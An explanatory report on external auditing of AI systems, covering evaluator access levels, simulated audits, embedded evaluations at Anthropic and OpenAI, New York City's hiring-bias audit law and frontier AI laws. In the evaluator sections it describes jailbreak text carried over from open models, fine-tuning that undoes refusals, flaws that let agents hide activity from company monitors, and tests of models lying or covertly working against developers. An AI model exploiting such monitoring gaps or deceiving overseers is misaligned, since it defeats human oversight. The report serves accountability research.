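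This answers much of the companies' case, because a public body checks who the researchers are and how they will handle personal data. In *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024) still thought the vetting too narrow and wanted investigative journalists and campaign groups to have access as well. Their main complaint was that the AI Act, the EU's other large technology law, gives researchers and civil society no comparable right to data or models, even for the "high-risk" systems it regulates most strictly. The maker of such a system often carries out the required assessment itself before the system goes on sale. Hartmann and colleagues called for amendments that would open at least the high-risk systems to outside auditors.

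Deborah Raji, who led the work on *Outsider Oversight*, had proposed something similar for the United States in Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021). She suggested that the FTC, which can already demand information from companies, share this access with certified auditors. Neither idea has become law. Vetted researchers in Europe can therefore request data on what Instagram recommends to teenagers, but they have no equivalent right to the scores that hiring software gave to men and women. They need a cooperative employer to get those scores, much as Obermeyer's team needed a hospital.

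<!-- For the editor: (1) The 2025 flaw-disclosure proposal is left out. The only page on it (S1) was found after the researcher had been told not to look for it elsewhere, and is marked as awaiting your decision. (2) No page supplied covers Sandvig v. Barr, Van Buren, the NYU ban, CrowdTangle, Cambridge Analytica, the open letter's signatories or the detail of Article 40; these are told from general knowledge and need checking at the primary sources. -->

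## Access and independence for evaluators the company invites

A developer can give invited evaluators access that no outsider can get, such as to an unreleased model, a version without safeguards or the records of its own AI agents. But the developer usually decides who gets this access and for how long, and it often has a say in what they publish. Buolamwini and Gebru could see only how IBM's and Microsoft's products classified photographs, but they didn't need anyone's approval to publish the error rates.

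### What a model's answers can't reveal

In 2024, evaluators who tested leading models by agreement with developers mostly had black-box access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argued that this was too little. Evaluators can try only a small fraction of a model's possible inputs, so they have to guess which ones matter and may miss a failure that occurs only after an odd string of characters. A developer that knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

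White-box access lets evaluators search for a model's failures with less guesswork. Because they can see the model's internal calculations, they can work out how each small change to an input would affect the output, then keep making the changes that lead towards a failure. Attackers used this method to develop several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, although they couldn't see inside either model. They developed the attack text on a model with published parameters, then tried the same text on the closed models.

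White-box access also lets evaluators train the model further. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but researchers have found that training on a small number of harmful examples can almost entirely undo this. By fine-tuning a model themselves, evaluators can find out what it would do for a criminal who stole it.

Casper and colleagues think that looking inside a model can sometimes show that a fault is absent, which is very hard to show from its answers alone. Their example is a chatbot that might adapt its answers to flatter a user's politics. An auditor with black-box access can read many conversations and find no flattery, but the next conversation might contain some. With white-box access, she can check whether the chatbot's internal state differs between users who say they are conservative and those who say they are liberal. If it doesn't, the chatbot has no basis for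 treating them differently. However, the methods for reading internal states are imperfect, and a capable chatbot's internal state probably does reflect what users have told it, so this check may seldom be reassuring.

Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have what they call "outside-the-box" access to training data, source code, documentation and the developer's own test results. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets, for example, found child-abuse material that others had overlooked.

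Google took the opposite view in 2021, while lobbying the European Union over the AI Act. It claimed there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code. This claim gets some support from the programmers who couldn't agree on what Reddit's published code did. But those programmers could also run the code, so their experience is an argument for giving auditors both the code and the ability to run it.

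Developers worry more about leaks. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors analyze the model through an interface that never releases its parameters, or having them work in a secure room at the company. They also point out that developers regularly recruit one another's researchers, so employees may be more likely than auditors to take secrets to a rival.

### Levels of access and time to use them

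Two evaluators who both report "pre-release access" may have had very different opportunities to test the model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes separately what evaluators can do with a model, what the developer tells them about it and how long they have to test it.

Charnock and colleagues combine access and information into three levels. At AL1, evaluators have black-box access and minimal information, such as a list of the model's safeguards. This might be enough for a minor update. At AL2, they can also see some internal values, fine-tune the model on their own data and learn how the developer ran its tests. Charnock and colleagues suggest this level for a model that is significantly more capable than earlier ones. At AL3, evaluators have white-box access and comprehensive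 information, including full reports of the developer's tests. This would suit a model whose release depends on the results.

Even AL1 covers a wide range, because it can include a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests.

Evaluators often have too little time to use the access they get. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. NPR reported that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, agreed to five business days with OpenAI's Astra and got four. In a few days, evaluators can run tests they already have, but if a model fails because their software was badly configured, they may not have time to fix it and try again. The low score will then make the model look safer than it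 is.

Longer tests take up more of the developer's staff time and can delay a release. The model may also change before the test ends, leaving evaluators with results for a version that nobody will use.

### Three simulated audits

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, compared the value of access to a model's internals with the value of more data or computing power. They trained a small neural network, called a probe, to do the auditor's job, and varied how deep its access to the audited model went, how many queries it got and how large it was. They knew the right answers, so they could measure how well each combination worked.

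The table's fairness row shows the change in the probe's average error. The other two rows use a score where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Audit task | Systems audited | Seeing inside the model | More queries | A larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | Error falls by 0.01–0.03 | Error falls by 0.04–0.10, if the probe is fairly large | Error falls by 0.02–0.10 |
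| Detecting switched answers | 1,500 small classifiers | Score rises from 0.50 to about 0.69 | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Rarely helps |
| Detecting lies | 4 language models | Score rises by 0.13 with the first internal layer | Score rises by 0.17 without internal access, 0.06 with it | Score rises by at most 0.035 |

The fairness gap is the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. If a lending model approves 60% of one group and 45% of another, the gap is 0.15. An auditor who tests 50 applicants from each group will typically be off by about 0.10, so the estimate is nearly useless. With 5,000 from each group, the typical error falls to about 0.01. Internal access adds little because the gap is calculated from the model's decisions, and the auditor mainly needs more of them.

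The result was very different when the simulated developer cheated by reporting the model's answer to a similar input that had received the opposite decision from the one the auditor submitted. A lender could do this by reporting a similar man's approval whenever an auditor asked about a woman its model had rejected. A probe that saw only the reported decision did no better than guessing, however many queries it had. The model's internal values helped because they contained traces of the input the developer had really used.

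Access was decisive here, but it didn't make the audit reliable. The score of about 0.69 averages the results for every amount of data and every probe size, so the best combinations did better, but many cheats would still go undetected. The simulated developer also handed over genuine internal values. A real developer might fake those too, though Goyal and colleagues think faking many layers consistently would be harder than changing one answer.

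The lie-detection task used language models with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters, which had been instructed to lie about simple true-or-false statements in some of their replies. A neural network processes its input in a series of layers, and almost all the benefit of internal access came from seeing the layer closest to the output. A probe with access to that layer and 100 transcripts scored 0.92 on average, while a probe with 3,000 transcripts but no internal access scored 0.90.

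The probes were much worse at detecting kinds of lies they hadn't seen in training. With the most training data and full access, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, so an auditor who bought a detector because of the 0.99 would greatly overestimate how well it detects new kinds of lies. On one kind, in which a model under pressure gives a different answer from its usual one, the probes did no better than chance on two of the language models. More training data often made the probes worse at detecting unfamiliar kinds of lies, perhaps because they had learned to recognize the effects of an instruction to lie.

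These experiments are good evidence against requiring the same access for every audit. A law on hiring software might achieve more by guaranteeing auditors enough applicant records than by opening up the model. But extra records won't help if auditors suspect the company is falsifying answers.

The experiments provide much less guidance on dangerous capability tests. The classifiers had only five inputs each, and none of the tasks required an auditor to bring out a hidden ability. The probes gave access to internal values but didn't allow fine-tuning a model or examining its training data, two of the things Casper and colleagues most want auditors to be able to do. Goyal and colleagues cite an earlier exercise in which a team with the training data and the model's parameters uncovered a hidden objective, while a team restricted to an ordinary interface did not.

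### METR's work inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Some dangers come from how a company uses its own models, and evaluators can't find these by questioning a model. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking the systems that monitor the company's AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the flaws this exposed. Monitoring covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so changing a single setting could hide an agent's activity.

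METR and Redwood Research went to OpenAI that summer to investigate the break-in at Hugging Face. It was the only outside investigation of the incident, and Goyal and colleagues list its restrictive terms. Three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

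OpenAI had planned for two days. It allowed two more visits after the researchers pointed out gaps in the data, and they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, according to Reuters. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

METR and Redwood changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. But they also disclosed that concern about deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. The disclosure is to their credit, and it shows that a company can influence a report without making a threat, because evaluators know they depend on future invitations.

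In a separate pilot between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine how OpenAI monitored its agents. They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary in October, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't checked the fixes. They also could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

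### From the September pledges to the November agreements

By then the heads of both companies had promised much more. In September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, who would have desks in its offices, company laptops and permissions like those of its own risk-assessment staff. He said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman then promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators access like that of employees.

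Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture also helps other companies adopt Anthropic's products, and NPR noted that neither firm's announcement addressed the potential conflict of interest. Anthropic is paying for the work directly. It acknowledged there was no settled way to fund such evaluations and said the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources, as CNBC (2026) reported.

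Despite the promise of editorial independence, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as recently as 5 October, according to two people familiar with the negotiations whom Reuters cited that month. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. They were discussing whether to have employees watch evaluators at work and whether to bar evaluators from working at two developers at once.

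Both companies disputed parts of this account. OpenAI said it was only redacting confidential information, not seeking approval over the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose any major redactions. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. However, it reserved the right to approve new firms' reports while establishing a working relationship with them. That is hard to reconcile with Amodei's pledge, and it gives Anthropic the most control over new firms, which are the least able to resist it.

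The companies had a reasonable concern about secrets, but readers may need the information the companies want to protect in order to judge the risk. If a report describes a flaw in a monitoring system without explaining how the system works, outsiders can't tell how serious the flaw is.

Also in October, OpenAI dismissed three employees. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to such groups. OpenAI disputed the employees' account, saying the three had violated its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information, and said it was still committed to embedding outside assessors. An outsider can't tell from these statements who is right. But if employees think they could be fired for talking to evaluators, evaluators will learn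 less from interviewing them, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo, which tests models for deception, would have six people at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would catch models that did.

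Mother Jones objected in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI could often approve the members of the evaluation teams and choose which employees they spoke to. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but its objections concern terms the organizations themselves announced. OpenAI also acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was glad that credible evaluators were getting access at all, but argued in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the agreements fell short of Altman's pledge.

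### How much assurance an invited evaluator can give

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. These levels depend on what evaluators receive, which Charnock's AL1 to AL3 describe, and also on how auditors check that material and how independent the auditors are.

| Level | Length | What auditors can examine | What they could still miss |
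|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | One system through black-box access, plus limited internal information | Any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Months | Some internal values, safety records and staff across several departments | Undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Several years | All models, and any process or decision they choose | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
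| AAL-4 | Continuous | Everything, including computing hardware, with unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They estimate, very roughly, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. In January 2026 they considered AAL-4 infeasible.

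The levels apply to the whole company because a sound finding about one system can give a false impression of the others. An auditor might correctly conclude that a developer's public chatbot is well protected and never learn about an internal model with fewer safeguards. An embedded evaluator can make the same mistake. METR's employee learned a great deal about part of Anthropic's monitoring in three weeks, but the work could provide little assurance about how Anthropic trains its models.

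The rules on independence become stricter at higher levels. At AAL-3, funding must come from someone other than the audited company. Anthropic's arrangement with Faculty would not meet this condition. In the trial of factory audits, auditors were more accurate when a central fund paid them, which suggests that the condition matters.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* covers the terms of an evaluator's stay at a company in more detail. The next table compares its recommendations with the terms Apollo announced for its work at OpenAI.

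| Term | Recommended | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Continuous | Four months |
| Access | Comparable to that of employees doing similar work, with reasons for any refusal | Selected models, data and records; OpenAI chooses the staff |
| Publication | Detailed reports at least quarterly | Two reports |
| Redaction | Sensitive information only; evaluators state whether redactions affect their conclusions | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable; Apollo can explain the effect on its conclusions |

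Apollo's terms come closest to the recommendations on redaction, and they are better than those of the summer pilot. But Apollo can't publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule keeps rumours out of the reports, but it also lets OpenAI suppress a warning that only its employees could give. Apollo can still disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

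Charnock and colleagues also want a senior employee to be accountable for the company's response to each report. Serious unresolved concerns would go to the board and, if the board doesn't resolve them, to a government body. They acknowledge that evaluators who stay for a long time may lose some independence, and suggest that colleagues who aren't embedded review the embedded evaluators' findings.

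Nuclear power has been cited as a precedent for continuous assessment, because at least two resident inspectors work at every American nuclear plant. But those inspectors work for a federal regulator, so the plant's owner can't replace them with a friendlier firm. An AI company that invites an evaluator can decline to renew the agreement.

The best evidence that an invited evaluator is independent would be an adverse finding published over the company's objection. METR and Redwood reported flaws in OpenAI's monitoring, but they had agreed to publish only a summary, which OpenAI could redact. A favourable report isn't evidence either way, because the company may have deserved it. Readers could recognize a finding published over an objection only if the evaluator disclosed what the company wanted removed and why the finding stayed in. They would also need to know whether the company gave the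 same evaluator access again.

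## What happened when New York City made bias audits compulsory

New York City has required employers to get bias audits of some hiring software since July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes the city as the first place in the world to require such audits of commercial algorithms. Few employers published an audit, the published audits had large gaps, and researchers still can't tell whether the law has reduced discrimination.

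### What employers must do

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to employers and employment agencies that use software to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city. They may use it only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and they have posted a summary of the results on their website. They must also give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice. Candidates can then ask for a different selection process, but the employer usually doesn't have to provide one.

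The auditor can't have helped build the software or hold a financial stake in the employer or the vendor. But the employer hires the auditor, an arrangement Raji and colleagues had warned against.

The law places no duty on the vendors that supply most of this software. An earlier version did, but lobbying shifted the duty to employers, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute report *Code & conduct* (Groves, 2024).

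The law also covers software only when the software replaces human judgement or "substantially" assists it. Under the city's final rules, that means the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. For example, an employer that gives the software's score 40% of the weight and two other factors 30% each needs an audit, but with the same software and applicants it wouldn't need one if it weighted all three equally and never let the score overrule the rest.

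### How the impact ratio works

The auditor calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants who move forward. The impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. If 40 of 100 women and 60 of 100 men move forward, the women's impact ratio is 0.40 ÷ 0.60, or 0.67.

Under the "four-fifths rule" in US employment guidance, federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. In this example, 48 women would have to move forward to reach 0.8. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, calls the rule "merely a rule of thumb". New York set no minimum ratio. An employer with a ratio of 0.67 complies with the audit law by publishing the figure, and can keep using the software. Other laws against discrimination still apply, but the agency that enforces the audit law, the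 city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, doesn't handle those claims itself. It refers them to a separate commission, according to its *DCWP AEDT Educational Roundtable with Audit Industry*.

Auditors must calculate the ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. In the city's worked example, women have a ratio of 0.98 compared with men, which is close to parity. But Native American women, of whom only 7 of 17 move forward, have a ratio of 0.79 compared with white men. If one more of them had moved forward, their ratio would have been 0.90.

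Small groups produce unstable numbers, so the rules let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Those 17 women are 0.7% of the applicants in the example, so the auditor could have omitted the only ratio below 0.8. The exclusion is statistically reasonable, but it repeatedly leaves out the same groups. Wright and colleagues found that published audits omitted 20% of impact ratios for this reason, mostly for Indigenous groups.

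When software scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor counts how many people in each group scored above the median. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, object that employers don't use the median as their cutoff. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median. The women's ratio in the audit is then 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 15 of them are men, the women's ratio at that cutoff is 0.33, which the audit would not show.

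The required calculations also leave out age, disability and pregnancy. They don't show whether the software chooses good workers, since software that picked applicants at random would have ratios close to 1.

### The search for published audits

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell students act as job seekers and search employers' websites for audits and notices, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 a notice. Of the 267 advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit. The researchers had deliberately included employers whose audits they already knew about, so the share of employers in general that had posted one is probably lower.

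The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Wright and colleagues list seven possible explanations for a missing audit or notice, and several involve no wrongdoing.

| Possible explanation | Would the employer be breaking the law? |
|---|---|
| It doesn't use such software | No |
| It uses the software but hasn't heard of the law | Yes, if the law covers its software |
| It has decided that the law doesn't cover its software | Only if it is wrong |
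| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using covered software |
| It has an audit but won't publish it | Yes, if it uses covered software |
| It sends the notice by email or post | No, but this doesn't excuse a missing audit |
| It posted the documents where the students didn't find them | Perhaps, because the rules require a conspicuous place |

An outsider usually can't tell which explanation is true. Wright and colleagues call this situation, in which researchers can count the employers that comply but not those that don't, "null compliance". When the team wrote to employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law didn't apply to them, which nobody outside those companies could check.

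Groves compares about 20 published audits with the city's roughly 200,000 employers, but many of those employers are small businesses that probably don't use hiring software, so the number that should have published an audit is unknown.

Gerchick and colleagues searched for much longer, and by November 2024 they had found 116 audits in 44 reports, posted by 31 organizations. They found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, although the law requires a new audit every year if the employer keeps using the software. Some employers had replaced the old audit with the new one at the same web address, which makes it hard to follow a tool's results over time.

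### What the published audits reveal

Wright and colleagues found that only 9 of the 386 impact ratios in the early audits were below 0.8, but employers may have withheld bad results. Auditors told researchers that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it, and that many hiring tools, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8. One employer had taken down an audit with low ratios before the study began. Someone who had worked for a vendor told Groves that everybody was scared of publishing a ratio below 0.8 because it was "basically grounds for a lawsuit".

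In the larger collection, however, 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. The two findings are closer than they seem, because each audit contains many ratios. If 2.3% of ratios are low, an audit with 20 independent ratios has a 37% chance of containing at least one low one. The larger collection also shows that employers publish some unfavourable results, though neither study can measure how many they withhold.

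Missing data makes even the favourable results doubtful. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and in several, these applicants far outnumbered the rest. Suppose an employer selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.9. Another 50 applicants didn't give their sex. If all 50 were women and the employer rejected them, the women's selection rate would fall to 45 of 150, or 30%, and the ratio to 0.6.

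Gerchick and colleagues did a similar calculation for the real audits that disclosed how many applicants were missing. In the worst case, which assumes that the missing applicants all belonged to one group, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. That assumption is unlikely to hold, and the figure fell to 28% when the researchers assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as everyone else.

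Some audits had little connection with real applicants and can easily become audit washing. The rules allow test data when there isn't enough historical data, and one auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. Employers can also share an audit based on pooled data from several companies, so readers often can't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. Another auditor declared that tools "passed" even when most applicants' demographic data was missing, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

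### Why the law achieved so little

The narrow definition excluded some software from the law. In ION Analytics' *NYC AI Audit Law*, an auditor reports that several clients put their audits aside after the final rules were published in April 2023, because they thought people had enough influence over their hiring decisions. One of Groves's interviewees called this a huge loophole, because an employer can say "there's always a human that ultimately clicks something".

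Employers' discretion is a separate problem, because even a broad definition would work badly if each employer could decide privately that it didn't apply. Wright and colleagues would extend the law to any system that reduces applicants' data to a simple score or ranking, however the employer claims to use it, which would leave less to interpret. They would also require employers to file audits in a public repository, where the audits would be easier to find and compare.

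Auditors also had trouble getting data. Many employers didn't record applicants' race or sex, and some argued that this meant they couldn't be biased. One company assumed that half its applicants were women because about half of Americans are. Some auditors guessed race and sex from people's names, which the rules prohibit. Others had to press vendors for records, because the employer that needed the audit didn't have them.

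Finally, employers had little reason to fear enforcement. It depended on complaints, yet applicants often don't know that software has assessed them. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring software to the city's 311 hotline, 75% never reached the department.

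The department had also checked 32 published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same audits and found at least 17 potential violations. The department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. Timko and Schmidt of DCI Consulting, which sells these audits, add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department's complaint records were incomplete. The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the software.

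The penalties were small too. A first violation costs at most $500 and later ones up to $1,500 a day, so Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year. A discrimination suit could cost much more, and a published audit could help someone bring one, so an employer with a bad result might choose to pay the fine rather than publish.

These causes reinforce one another, but employers' discretion seems the most basic. Better data would improve the audits that employers already publish but wouldn't produce many more, and larger fines won't deter an employer that can plausibly claim the law doesn't apply to it.

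The law had some good effects. Auditors told Groves that it had established a standard test and led some companies to adopt wider safeguards. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using automated hiring tools for New York jobs. It's unclear whether this made its hiring fairer, because the law doesn't require anyone to measure the bias of human recruiters.

### Which problems would recur with frontier developers

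Confusion over who must comply would mostly disappear. A regulator can't easily list every New York employer that ranks résumés with software, but it can list the companies that train frontier models, because there are few of them and the training requires enormous computing power. If one failed to publish a required audit, people would notice. A developer could still conceal an internal model, or argue that an updated model wasn't different enough to need a new audit.

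Missing demographic data would also matter much less, because a test of hacking ability doesn't depend on anyone's race or sex. A frontier developer has its own model and records, so its auditor wouldn't have to get them from a separate vendor. But the auditor would still depend on the developer to hand everything over, as METR and Redwood Research depended on OpenAI.

Under a law on frontier models, it would be harder to agree on what the results mean than it was in New York. The city's rules define the impact ratio in one line, yet auditors applied it inconsistently. In 54% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues examined, at least one ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate. There is no such formula for whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, note that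 even New York's law left auditors to work out how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. A frontier model law that did the same would leave auditors much more to work out.

Weak enforcement could easily recur if dangerous capability tests became compulsory. The department overlooked problems in bias audits, which consist largely of division, and judging whether evaluators tried hard enough to bring out a model's cyber abilities takes much rarer skills. A regulator that supervised only a few companies could at least read every report closely, if it could hire the experts. Penalties would have to be far larger, because a company that can comfortably pay $1 million for an audit can also ignore a fine of $1,500 a day.

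Like employers, frontier developers might fear lawsuits. If a model contributed to a disaster, published test results could help victims show that the developer knew of the danger. A law that requires publication but sets no limit on acceptable risk would give developers the same incentive as employers to withhold bad results, unless a regulator received the full results directly.

New York's law also relied on job seekers to read the audits and respond by asking for another process or applying elsewhere. That was unrealistic when trained students could seldom find the audits. People at risk from a cyberattack or an engineered virus don't have that choice, because they may never have used the model.

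## What laws on frontier AI now require

Laws on frontier models mostly follow the capability-testing tradition. They cover mass deaths, weapons and cyberattacks, and leave discrimination to other laws, such as New York City's, or to other parts of the same law. They differ a great deal in who must examine the model and whether a bad result has any consequence.

### The two tracks of Executive Order 14110

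President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, addressed both traditions' concerns but assigned them to different officials. For frontier models it relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets a president direct industry for national defence. These provisions targeted models that could help with weapons of mass destruction, carry out powerful cyberattacks or escape human control. A company training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the government and share the results of its red-team tests, but the order did not specify any result that would block the model's release.

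The civil-rights duties went to agencies that already dealt with discrimination. The Department of Labor had to publish guidance for federal contractors that used AI in hiring, and housing officials had to publish guidance on tenant screening. In March 2024 the White House budget office added stricter rules for the government's own use of AI. By December, an agency using AI that affected people's rights had to assess its impact, test it in realistic conditions and look for discrimination. If it couldn't, it generally had to stop using the AI.

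Government benefits offices using untested software faced a firmer rule than developers whose models had alarming capabilities. The rule applied only to government, and private employers got little more than guidance.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, which ended the reporting duty for frontier models. The budget office replaced its rules that April but kept impact assessments and testing for important federal uses, so some accountability requirements remained after the capability requirements ended.

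### Uses and models in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates uses and models separately. It bans a few uses outright, including most emotion recognition at work, which the AI Now Institute had wanted banned. It classifies others as high-risk, such as software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a university place. The maker of a high-risk system must check its data for bias and manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights before selling it. The maker usually certifies its own compliance. Public bodies and some private users, such as lenders, must also assess how the system could affect people's rights.

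The EU AI Act places separate duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's 2023 executive order. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

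The duties for models have applied since August 2025. The EU has postponed those for high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rules on model capabilities will therefore have applied for more than two years before the rules on hiring software do.

### Discrimination in the Code of Practice

The two tracks overlap because the Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights. Whether developers would have to test for such harm depended on the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted to explain how developers could meet their duties. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must use other means to show that it complies.

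| Version | Place of discrimination |
|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | On the list of systemic risks that developers would assess |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Still on the list, as large-scale illegal discrimination |
| Third draft, March 2025 | On a separate list of risks for developers to consider |
| Final text, July 2025 | An example of a risk to consider, but not one of the four that developers must always assess |

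Developers must fully assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but they decide whether any of these is serious enough to need a full assessment.

Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act objected to the third draft of the voluntary code, arguing that it narrowed a law legislators had already agreed on. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, withdrew from the drafting because it thought the code neglected threats to reliable information.

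The best argument for the change is that the Act limits systemic risk to dangers specific to the most capable models. A small, old hiring program can discriminate as badly as a frontier model, and the high-risk rules are meant to deal with that discrimination. The weakness of this argument is that one model can underlie many products. If 1,000 employers bought different hiring tools built on the same biased model, an applicant could meet the same bias at all of them, while the high-risk rules would have each maker check its own tool.

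The final code is stronger on outside evaluation. Besides running its own tests, a developer must have qualified independent evaluators test the model. It may skip the independent tests if the model is as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it searched properly and found nobody qualified. After release, it must give some outside evaluators free access and must not retaliate against those who follow rules on user data and disclosure. This is close to the safe harbor that Longpre and colleagues proposed, though it protects only evaluators who test for systemic risks.

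A company that signs the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice may not release a model until it judges the systemic risk acceptable, but the company writes the criteria for that judgement. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

### From California's veto to the Illinois audit

US legislators tried for two years to require audits of frontier AI developers. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill would have required yearly outside audits, starting in 2026, for developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm.

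Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it targeted the largest models whether or not they were used in risky settings, and that smaller models might be just as dangerous. Many accountability researchers would also say that harm depends on use, but the veto did not replace the bill with a requirement to audit risky uses.

California's next attempt, SB 53, became law in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act followed that December. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) lists what such laws commonly require: risk assessments, published reports on new models, a framework for managing risk, and incident reports. Advocates pushed for compulsory audits in both states, but neither final law requires them, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. California still requires large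 developers to follow the frameworks they publish, which gives their voluntary promises some legal force.

Illinois restored the audit requirement with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. From January 2028, developers must hire an independent auditor every year if they have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million.

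The act covers only catastrophic risk, which means a material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert help with a weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without real human oversight, or evades control. A model that unfairly rejected a million job applicants would not meet this definition, and a chatbot whose bad medical advice killed 100 people in separate incidents over a year probably would not either.

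### What the Illinois auditor will check

The auditor mainly determines whether the developer has complied with the act, which includes following its own framework. Suppose the developer promises in its framework to run ten cyber tests before each release. If it runs all ten, it has kept that promise, even if the tests are too easy to reveal a dangerous ability. Goodman and Tréhu saw the same weakness in Europe's audits of online platforms.

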